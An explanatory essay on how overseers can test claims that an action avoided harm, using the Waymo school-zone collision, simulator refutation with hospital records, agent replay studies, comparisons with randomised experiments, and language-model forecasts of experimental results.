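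The evidence comes from one registry of 20 specialist hospitals, where doctors followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on their decisions. The study's only author, Kihun Rhee, works for JLK, a South Korean medical AI company, although the finding that a learned policy probably does not beat doctors would not help sell one.

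## Evidence from simulation and replay

A simulator can produce an outcome for any action, including one that nobody has taken. That makes simulation attractive to a developer who wants to show that an alternative would have been worse, especially when the dispute concerns a single event. The overseer then has to judge whether the simulator is right about what would have happened.

### A collision near a school

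On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had just got out of a car in a queue and was crossing the street quickly.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company added that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its driving software. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so if both figures are right, the human would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

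The car's software braked without generating a justification. Waymo made the comparison and the claim afterwards, and it had an obvious interest in the result.

The first speed is what actually happened, and investigators can check it against video and the car's logs. The second is an estimate for a hypothetical driver, so it depends entirely on the model.

### The attentive driver in the model

Waymo does not name the model in its statement, but the description fits NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes the model's two main parts.

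The first part predicts when the driver starts to respond. It assumes that people brake or swerve when something violates their expectations, so it measures the delay from the moment of surprise. The delay is shorter when the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard than when a danger develops slowly. Waymo based this part on studies of people driving in ordinary traffic, because laboratory tests with a fixed signal give inaccurate estimates of response times on real roads. The second part predicts the evasive manoeuvre. To apply the model to a crash, the company also has to supply the scene, including the starting speed and the child's position at each moment.

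The estimated impact speed depends heavily on when the human starts braking. Suppose the car and the human would both brake at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the two-metre difference in 0.27 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo is claiming that the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did. If the human braked a tenth of a second sooner than that, the impact speed would fall to about 12 mph, and if they braked a tenth of a second later, it would rise to 16 mph. Attentive people's reaction times can easily differ by that much, so Waymo should have given a range instead of a single figure.

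The model has some support because Waymo drew on real driving data and published the method in two peer-reviewed papers. But the peer review did not cover the inputs for this crash. Waymo also acknowledges that no human driver is always attentive, so nobody can check the whole model against one. Researchers could check parts of it by running it on recorded near misses that were not used to build it and comparing its timing with that of drivers who were watching the road.

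Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It replaced the human drivers with its own software, which avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind. The human baseline was fairly easy to beat, because some of the real drivers may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted.

The company then used NIEON as a more demanding baseline for the same crashes. In simulations where a conflict arose, NIEON prevented 62.5% of collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The summary does not give the number of collisions, but 10 and 12 out of 16 would match those percentages exactly. If there were 16, Waymo's software prevented two more collisions than NIEON.

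Such reconstructions have two other weaknesses. They rely on an assumption about how the other vehicle would have moved if the first had behaved differently. They also cannot be used to find crashes that only an automated car would cause, because every case started as a crash involving human drivers.

### Caution before the child appeared

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the girl came into view. A child stepping out between cars at school drop-off is foreseeable. NIEON measures how well a driver reacts once the conflict is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down.

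The objection could reverse the comparison. The human in the earlier calculation starts braking a quarter of a second later than the car. If that driver had approached at 12 mph instead of 17 and seen the girl from the same distance, they would probably have stopped before reaching her. But a typical driver might have been going faster than 17 mph, and then the comparison would favour Waymo by more than the company claimed.

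Preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board include facts that help both sides. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. But it was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance it would cover in under two seconds at that speed. It had also just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, and the girl came from a queue of five cars waiting at that junction. The findings do not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

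Police said the girl was outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for blame, but it does not show how fast a careful driver would have been going.

Waymo's work on the Chandler crashes may partly answer Koopman. The company reported that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without urgent manoeuvres, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. The software can therefore drive cautiously, though this does not establish that it was cautious enough in Santa Monica. The finding also supports Koopman's view that much of safe driving happens before the NIEON comparison begins.

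The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January. NHTSA (2026) asked whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which is closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's.

The agency later asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users, and every relevant analysis or simulation, including drafts. Asking for drafts is sensible because a company that ran several versions of the human driver could otherwise publish only the most flattering one. The public copy of Waymo's reply appears to withhold the answers. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on the company to release its video.

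The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its findings in March. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal in November, mentioned NHTSA's January investigation but reported no outcome. Investigators with the car's logs could rerun the simulation over a range of approach speeds and response times to see how much Waymo's claim depends on the hypothetical driver it chose.

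### Refuting a simulator with records

Hospitals have a better chance of testing simulators, because they have records of thousands of patients. Cornish and colleagues study digital twins, which are simulators that predict how a real process will respond to different actions. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition x₀ and every sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T,

distribution of the twin's outcomes = distribution of real outcomes if those actions were taken.

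The definition concerns the spread of outcomes among similar patients, so even a correct twin generally could not show what would have happened to a particular patient.

An auditor cannot certify a twin from records alone when some patients received different treatment. If the records could guarantee that the twin was correct, the auditor could use it to work out what would have happened under any sequence of treatments, which the theorem described earlier rules out. Certification therefore requires a further assumption, such as no hidden confounding.

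Cornish and colleagues try to refute a digital twin. They look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct, then test whether the records contradict them. One contradiction refutes the twin, no matter how much the doctors knew and did not record. Passing many such tests does not establish that the twin is correct.

The statements come from worst-case bounds like Manski's, extended to be more useful for treatment over several hours. Suppose a hospital wants to test a twin's predictions for patients in shock who get fluids in the first hour and nothing in the second. It focuses on patients whose blood pressure recovers after the fluids, and it has these records of 1,000 patients.

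| | Patients | Got nothing in the second hour | Of these, stable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids, pressure recovered | 450 | 405 | 385 |
| Fluids, pressure did not recover | 450 | 45 | 10 |
| No fluids in the first hour | 100 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Manski's method ignores what happened to blood pressure along the way. Of the 450 patients who followed the whole sequence, 395 were stable. Anywhere from none to all of the other 550 could have been stable under that sequence. Between 39.5% and 94.5% of all patients would therefore have been stable, a range so wide that few twins would fail the test.

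The extended method leaves out the 450 patients whose pressure did not recover after fluids, but keeps the 100 who got no fluids, because nobody knows whether fluids would have restored their pressure. Of the remaining 550 patients, 385 followed the sequence and were stable, and 145 did not follow it. So among patients whose pressure recovers after fluids, between 70% and 96% would be stable if they followed the sequence. The range is narrower because doctors seldom give more treatment to someone who has recovered, so most of this group followed the sequence. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the range further without more assumptions.

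To run the test, the auditor starts the twin from the conditions of real patients, applies the same treatments, and keeps the simulated patients whose pressure recovers. If only 50% of them are stable, the twin seems to be wrong. Both figures come from limited samples, however, so the auditor needs a margin of error for each. Cornish and colleagues mainly use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any sample size if the outcome has known limits. For a percentage based on n cases, tested at significance level α, the margin is

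√(ln(2/α) / 2n).

With 550 real patients, 550 simulated ones and a 5% significance level, each margin is 5.8 points. The test would reject a twin that predicted 55%, because 55 + 5.8 is below 70 − 5.8, but it would not reject one that predicted 60%.

An auditor who runs many tests will find some contradictions by chance, so each test has to be stricter. With 1,442 tests, the strictest threshold raises each margin to about 10 points, and the twin would then have to predict less than 50% for a test to contradict it. The method produces few false positives, but it will miss many real errors.

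### Testing a simulator of sepsis

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Its developers had checked it mainly against published medical values and expert opinion. Cornish and colleagues used data from the first four hours of each stay for 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database used to develop the AI Clinician. As in the AI Clinician study, doctors could choose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, but here they could do so every hour.

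The researchers used 583 patients to choose which treatments, patient groups and measurements to test, and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. If they had used the same patients for both, they could have mistaken coincidences in the data for confirmed results. They looked at 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, and limited each to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles so that Hoeffding's inequality would apply. They ended up with 1,442 hypotheses, which they tested with 26,115 simulated patients.

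They rejected at least one hypothesis for ten of the 14 measurements. The table gives some of the results, along with those from Manski's simpler bounds, which allow fewer hypotheses.

| Measurement | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Blood potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
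| Blood glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

Pulse also consistently produced chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low, and sodium and glucose levels that were too high. Its developers can use this pattern to look for the fault, and doctors can avoid relying on those outputs for similar patients.

A more obvious test would compare the simulator with patients who received the treatment. Cornish and colleagues found that this could mislead in both directions. For blood bicarbonate, the simulated and recorded averages were close under one combination of treatment and patient group, yet the bounds refuted the simulator in the first hour. Under another combination, the averages were further apart, but the simulator could still have been right. They also found two cases in which the recorded and simulated glucose readings looked almost the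 same, but the bounds refuted the simulator in only one.

Hidden confounding can distort the recorded average more in some groups than in others. If nearly every patient in a group followed the treatment sequence, the recorded average must be close to the true one, so even a small gap between the recorded and simulated averages is evidence against the simulator. Hidden differences between patients could explain a large gap in a group where few followed the sequence.

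The study's results are only indirect evidence about claims of avoided harm. It tested measurements over four hours, not deaths, and a simulator that gets those measurements wrong may still correctly estimate the difference between two treatments. For example, if it overestimates sodium by the same amount under both treatments, the errors cancel when the two are compared.

The opposite problem, that a wrong simulator can pass, is more worrying. In the earlier hospital example, the worst-case range for deaths was 25% to 75% if everyone got the drug and 11% to 61% if nobody did. A simulator that predicted 30% with the drug and 50% without it would pass both tests, and so would one that predicted the reverse, even though they disagree about whether the drug prevents deaths or causes them. A developer who reports that a simulator "passed validation against real records" may therefore have shown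 very little about which action is less harmful.

The test assumes that future patients resemble those in the records, so a simulator could pass and then fail at a hospital with different patients. The test will also miss an error confined to a group that nobody tested, and Cornish and colleagues describe their own way of choosing groups as ad hoc.

### Rerunning a software agent

An overseer can sometimes restore a software environment to an earlier state and try the alternative action. This comes much closer to observing a counterfactual than any analysis of patient records, because the files, the database and the agent can all be the same as before.

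*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test whether one AI model can find the decisive mistake in another's work. AI agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop called OpsWorld. When an agent fails a task, a second model reads the full record and proposes a different action at one step. Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the proposed action, and let the original agent continue alone. A program then checks whether the final refunds, stock levels and emails are exactly right.

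Success after the change does not prove that the change caused it, because language models choose their words partly at random and may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis therefore include what they call a placebo, in which they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the effect of replacing action a with a′ at step t is

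effect = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a),

where k is the number of reruns of each kind, five in this study.

In the placebo, the agent restarted and repeated its original action. For the 62 failures in the main test, restarting just before the first irreversible action led to success only 3.5% of the time on average. When the restart came at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. An overseer who reran such a task once with a proposed fix and saw it succeed could easily credit the fix for a success that was due to luck.

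One task shows how much the choice of fix mattered. The agent had calculated compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer a faulty email. Thirteen models proposed fixes.

| Proposed repair | Models | Success with repair | Success with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Rewrite the email, in other words | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one order earlier | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
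| Look up a different order earlier | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last repair made matters worse, although the model that proposed it had read the whole record and knew that the task had failed.

Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32 points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

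Agreement between models was a helpful but imperfect guide to which repairs would work. When a model chose the step most others chose, its repair raised success by 48 points on average, compared with 31 points for other steps. But GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with the majority most often, ranked eighth for successful repairs. An overseer who asks several models what would have prevented a failure should test the popular answer before accepting it.

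In a second experiment, models watched recorded runs step by step, without knowing whether the run would fail, and could replace one action before it took irreversible effect. This resembles the situation of an AI supervisor that stops an action and claims to have prevented harm, and here a rerun can check the claim. On the 62 runs heading for failure, interventions by five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. On 25 runs that were going to succeed, the supervisors intervened one to eight times and did almost no damage.

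At least one model was better at explaining how to avoid a failure than at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it knew the run had failed, but by only 31 points when it had to intervene as the run unfolded. It tended to intervene early and make the agent look something up, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The gap was significant for this model, but not for the three others tested in both experiments. A system's convincing account of how an accident could have been avoided is therefore weak evidence that the system would have avoided it.

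Five reruns are too few to settle a claim about a single event. If each action succeeds about half the time, an overseer needs about 190 reruns of each to estimate the difference in their success rates to within ten percentage points. That may be feasible for software, provided the restored state is accurate. Canale and Soulis checked theirs by repeating every earlier action and confirming that each response from the environment matched the original exactly.

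### Keeping the randomness the same

Reruns with fresh randomness estimate how often an agent would succeed from a given point, but they do not show what would have happened on the disputed occasion with the same luck. An evaluator can get closer to that by reusing the random numbers from the original run.

Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random. One way to make the choice is to draw a random number U for each token from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest value of

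log(probability) + U.

This gives each token exactly the probability the model assigned to it. If the software saves the values of U, an evaluator can change the instructions and rerun the model with the same values.

Suppose an agent must either restart a server or wait, and each option is one token. Under the original instructions, a restart is 60% likely. The random numbers are 0.2 for restarting and 1.0 for waiting.

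| Chance of a restart under the instructions | Score for restarting | Score for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (original) | −0.31 | 0.08 | Wait |
| 65% | −0.23 | −0.05 | Wait |
| 70% | −0.16 | −0.20 | Restart |

If a replay reuses the original random numbers, a slight change in the instructions doesn't affect the decision, but a larger one reverses it. Over many occasions, raising the probability of one option from 60% to 65% would change 5% of decisions. With fresh random numbers, the second decision would differ from the first 47% of the time, mostly because of chance rather than the change in instructions.

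The evaluator needs to know how the original software made its random choices. With three or more options, two methods can assign every option the same probability and still give different answers about what the agent would have done on a particular occasion. The two drugs with identical death rates but different effects on individuals pose a similar problem. Unlike a hospital, a developer can resolve it by recording the method and its random numbers.

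The environment is harder to replay, because nobody records the random events that affected the result. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) proposes a way to estimate those events for language-model agents that control equipment. In the paper, an agent turns an operator's written request into settings for a 5G base station and reports how the network performed. The operator can then ask what would have happened after a different request.

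Their method first uses a neural network, trained on simulated examples, to infer the likely conditions at the time from the observed performance. It then reruns the agent on the new request with the agent's original random numbers, and passes the new settings to a simulator of the network the agent configures, under the inferred conditions. Finally, the agent writes a new report, again with its original random numbers.

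Farzaneh and colleagues measured accuracy using a detailed network emulator in place of a real network. They could rerun the emulator with the same random seed to obtain the true counterfactual result. The simulator inside their method was a simplified version of the emulator. The table compares average errors on 100 test cases.

| Method | Error in data speed | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same randomness, inferred conditions, simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
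| Fresh run on the full emulator | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Fresh run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

For a question about one occasion, the simplified simulator run under that occasion's conditions was more accurate than the full emulator run under fresh ones, so matching the circumstances mattered more than copying the system perfectly.

That result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The simulator and the "real" network shared the same software and layout, whereas a real network would differ from its simulator in ways nobody had anticipated. Farzaneh and colleagues also offer a version that produces several possible reports and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one is close to the truth. But calibrating it requires cases in which the true counterfactual is known, and these are available from an emulator but not from a live network.

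### When other people would have reacted

A replay is most reliable when the restored system contains everything that responds to the agent. OpsWorld meets this condition because the shop changes only when the agent uses a tool, so no customer answers an email or disputes a refund. Most agents that act on the open internet do not work in such a closed system.

Suppose an agent shuts down a shop's payment page because it suspects fraud, and its developer claims that this saved $50,000. An overseer can restore the shop's software from a backup and let the suspicious payments go through, but this doesn't reproduce how the people involved would have responded. The bank might have blocked the payments, a member of staff might have noticed after the second one, or the thief might have tried to steal more after the first success.

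Recorded messages are reliable only until the replayed agent does something different, because later messages reply to actions it did not take in the replay. If the agent originally asked a customer for proof of identity, a replay in which it never asks cannot reuse the customer's answer. Crash reconstructions have the same problem, because a pedestrian might have hesitated or sped up if the approaching car had been moving differently.

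An overseer can still use replay to check part of such a claim. If an agent blocked a command and its developer says this saved 4,000 files, the overseer can run the command on a copy of the system and count the files that disappear. Whether the loss would have harmed anyone depends on how soon the staff would have noticed and whether they would have restored a backup. A developer could use language models to play the staff, but this adds another simulator, which the overseer would need to check against records of how real staff responded to similar losses.

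## Comparing counterfactual estimates with the results of experiments

An overseer who can't check an estimate can still test the method that produced it on questions with known answers. Randomised experiments provide such answers, because they measure average effects without relying on the assumption that the records contain every confounder. The overseer can apply the method to the same question while withholding the experiment's result, compare the two answers, and repeat this for many experiments. The overseer can then use the method's track record to judge its estimates where no experiment exists.

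### A job-training programme

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known early test of this kind in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe his study and reanalyse the data. His experimental data came from the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former drug addicts, ex-offenders and school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned people to training or a control group. In LaLonde's samples, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

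LaLonde then set the experiment's control group aside and replaced it with people from two national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment might have done. He tried seven regression methods, which adjusted for different combinations of age, education, race and past earnings. All seven gave similar answers with the real controls, but with the survey controls the answers varied widely, and many suggested that training had greatly reduced people's earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones.

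The survey members were a poor match for the trainees. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the training, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two surveys. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much better results by comparing trainees only with similar survey members. They used men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The experiment showed a gain of $1,794 for these men, and Dehejia and Wahba's estimates came close to it.

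Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with a range of modern methods. With controls from one survey, every method that adjusted for the men's backgrounds found a positive effect, and several came near the experimental figure. With controls from the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they kept only men with close counterparts in that survey, all the estimates turned negative, while the matching experimental figure was a gain of $306. The margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

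Imbens and Xu also ran a negative control, using earnings in 1975, before the training began. The survey comparisons generally failed it, so hidden differences between the groups probably remained. They warn that the close matches with the first survey may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". One match is weak evidence for a method, especially when researchers already know the experimental result they hope to reproduce.

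### Drug trials and insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 drug trials using insurance claims. The researchers took each trial's rules for who could join, which treatments to compare and what to count as the outcome, and applied them to patients in the claims data, a method called target trial emulation. Heyard and colleagues explain in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* that the project used three databases and chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose main features could be measured in claims. Across the 32 trials, the correlation between the effects estimated from claims and those measured in the trials was 0.82.

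*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including that project. The correlation was only 0.58 overall, but it was 0.83 in 62 comparisons where the records allowed a close imitation of the trial.

In 84 of the 106 comparisons, chance could explain the difference between the emulation's result and the trial's. If the emulations had no bias and answered the same question as the trials, about 101 should have passed this test. Imprecise studies also pass more easily, because a wide margin of error is compatible with a wide range of results. The pass rate was 87% for emulations that closely imitated their trials and 68% for the others.

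Hidden confounding is only one possible reason for the failures. Heyard and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to three features of the trials. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims data miss them. Some trials made patients stop existing medicines on entry, which doctors rarely require in ordinary care. Some drugs took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary records may not be followed for long enough. In such cases, the emulation may have correctly estimated a slightly different effect from the one the trial measured.

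An overseer can use this record to estimate how much error to expect. Emulations based on claims data gave relative risks about 11% lower than the trials did, on average. Because the outcomes are harmful events, a lower ratio makes a treatment look more protective, although Wang and colleagues describe this as underestimating the treatment effect. The hospital's figures of 35% and 40% mortality give a relative risk of 0.875. If that estimate had the same average bias, the true ratio would be about 0.98, and the drug would save fewer than one patient in a hundred instead of five. The correction depends on the outcome, though, and for respiratory outcomes emulations gave ratios 20% higher than the trials.

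Only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol, so readers often cannot tell whether researchers adjusted their analysis after seeing the trial's result. An overseer who commissions such a test should collect the estimate before releasing the trial's result.

### Advertising and other online tests

Online companies run far more experiments than hospitals do. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, in which the company withheld a campaign from randomly chosen users. They then tried to estimate each campaign's effect without the random control group, by comparing people who saw the ads with people who did not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 recorded characteristics of each user. The table gives the median estimated increase from the ads under each approach.

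| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early interest, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical error was large and always overstated how well the ads worked. Facebook shows ads to people who seem likely to respond, and many of them would have bought the product anyway. Even 5,000 characteristics did not capture everything that made those people different, so an overseer should not accept a large number of recorded variables as evidence against hidden confounding. Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked for Facebook three hours a week to get access to the data, and Moakler was an employee of its parent company, Meta. The result is not obviously favourable to the company, since its ads looked much less effective in the experiments.

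Off-policy evaluation should be more accurate when a company has logged the probability of every choice its software made. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) tested this on past data from a commercial system that recommends products. In an A/B test, some users get the present version and others, chosen at random, get a new one. The researchers used the records of users who got the present version to estimate how much better the new one would do, then compared the estimate with the difference the test measured. Standard methods that cap large importance weights gave a poor trade-off between bias and noise, so the researchers developed corrected versions. However, the textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that offline comparisons, many of which use simpler measures, often correlate weakly or not at all with live ones.

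When an offline estimate and a small live test disagree, the live test may be wrong. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) found that A/B tests can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation does. The two groups in a live test contain different people, so the chance errors in both groups add to the error in the comparison. An offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same records, so some of the errors cancel.

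### Language models as forecasters of experiments

A language model that defends an action often has no relevant dataset and relies on what it learned in training. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement by asking models to predict the results of experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which should not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

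Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers 276 experiments on behaviour in real settings. It reports 78% accuracy in predicting their conclusions, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. An overseer cannot tell from a correlation or a percentage of correct conclusions whether a model gets the size of an effect right. For example, a model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation.

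Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured the size of models' forecasting errors. She gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked for numerical forecasts, using only papers that came out after each model's training data ended. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, of which 862 questions from 21 papers were eligible for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model. Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations of the outcome so that different outcomes could be compared.

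| Forecast, for the 21 newest papers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's average absolute error was 0.098 standard deviations. For an outcome such as a 40% risk of death, that is about 4.8 percentage points, roughly the entire benefit the hospital's system claimed for its drug. Part of the error is noise in the published results, and the median error was only about half as large. Forecasts this good would help someone plan a study, but they are not accurate enough to tell whether mortality is 35% or 40%.

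The models' stated uncertainty was fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models did so 75% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges did so only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. The newer models slightly overestimated the differences between effects. When Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 larger than another, the real difference was 0.086 on average.

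These results may not hold for vaguer questions. Vivalt's procedure generated 14,103 questions from the study plans, but most had no clear match in the published results. Studies with longer descriptions also tended to be easier to forecast, and a claim about avoided harm may come with almost no description.

### Memory and knowledge of the treatment

A model can score well because it has memorised a published result. Vivalt guarded against this by searching for earlier disclosures of the results and asking the models to report anything they recalled. The models reported nothing for the papers she used, but they recognised some results from papers she had already excluded. They still outperformed the average-effect benchmark after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best.

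*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to establish that a result was not already public. The platform it describes asks for predictions about drug trials, such as whether a treatment will beat its comparator, and scores only trials with no public results before the deadline. When the researchers checked 50 trials thought to meet this condition by hand, they found that one trial's results had appeared in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

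They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on trials whose results had appeared before its training data ended. It predicted whether a trial would meet its goal with 80% accuracy for these trials and 58% for later ones. They suggest that remembering the results helped. But GPT-5, which they did not flag as having seen the earlier results in training, fell from 78% to 58% on the same two sets, so the later questions may simply have been harder. Simple statistical models trained on past trials often did about as well as these language models. All of the language models are now more than a year old.

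Comparing two models can show whether a model predicts some trials better because it remembers their results or because those trials are easier to predict. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) used cancer trials that finished after one model's training data ended but before another's did. Only the later model could have seen the results of those trials. If it outperforms the earlier model by more on those trials than on trials that finished after both cut-offs, memory is a likely reason. If its lead is the same on both sets, it is probably a better forecaster.

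Accurate predictions can also come from knowing about the disease rather than the treatment. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for this with registered drug trials. Each model predicted the difference between two groups in a trial, first with the full registered description and then with everything that identified the treatment removed. Koyun defines interventional skill as

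IS = 1 − (mean squared error knowing the treatment) / (mean squared error not knowing it).

A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment did not help. The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials.

| Model | Error removed, relative to predicting the average effect | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on past trials | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
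| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

Every model looks useful in the first column, but the second shows that the statistical model did worse when it was given the treatment, so its accuracy came from other features of the trials. Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign 86% of the time when Koyun swapped the two groups, which shows that it did use the treatment. Knowing the treatment probably contributes somewhat more than these scores indicate, because the rest of a description often contains clues about the drug. A language model that was not given the treatment still predicted the class of drug correctly 45% of the time.

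Some of Sonnet's score could come from memorized trial results in its training data. Koyun could rule this out only for Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials completed after Llama's training data ended. On those comparisons, Llama's interventional skill was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12. Even with that score, Sonnet's typical error was about 15 percentage points, three times the benefit claimed for the hospital's drug.

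In the simulated societies of *CivWorldBench* (2026), some models predicted the correct direction of an effect but overestimated its size so much that a forecast of no effect would have been closer. This happens whenever a forecast is more than twice the true effect. An AI system may therefore be right that its action prevented harm, but give an estimate of the amount that is less accurate than zero.

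### Randomising a share of real cases

Overseers can run their own experiment by requiring a system in use to take the alternative action in a small, randomly chosen share of cases. The outcomes of those cases show what would have happened, on average, to the others. Suppose a payment company's software blocks purchases that look fraudulent. If it lets through a random one in every hundred of the purchases under $50 that it would otherwise block, the company can see how many were fraudulent and estimate the losses it avoided by blocking the rest. The overseer should control the random draw so that the system cannot skew the comparison by choosing which cases go into each group.

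The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. For 35% and 40%, this gives 1,470 in each group, or 2,940 altogether. If the hospital had randomised its 1,000 patients, 500 to each option, it would have had only a 37% chance of detecting the five-point benefit.

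The hospital could give the drug to most patients and withhold it from the rest, but the study would then take longer. The last column assumes that the system's claim is correct.

| Share who go without the drug | Total patients needed | Patients without the drug | Expected extra deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,940 | 1,470 | 73 |
| 10% | 8,330 | 830 | 42 |
| 5% | 15,820 | 790 | 40 |
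| 1% | 76,070 | 760 | 38 |

If the drug works, withholding it from 10% of patients instead of 50% spares many of them harm. Reducing the share below 10% makes the study much longer and spares few additional patients. If the hospital admits 1,000 such patients a year, a study that withholds the drug from 5% would take almost 16 years, and nearly all patients in that time would be taking a drug that might be useless or harmful.

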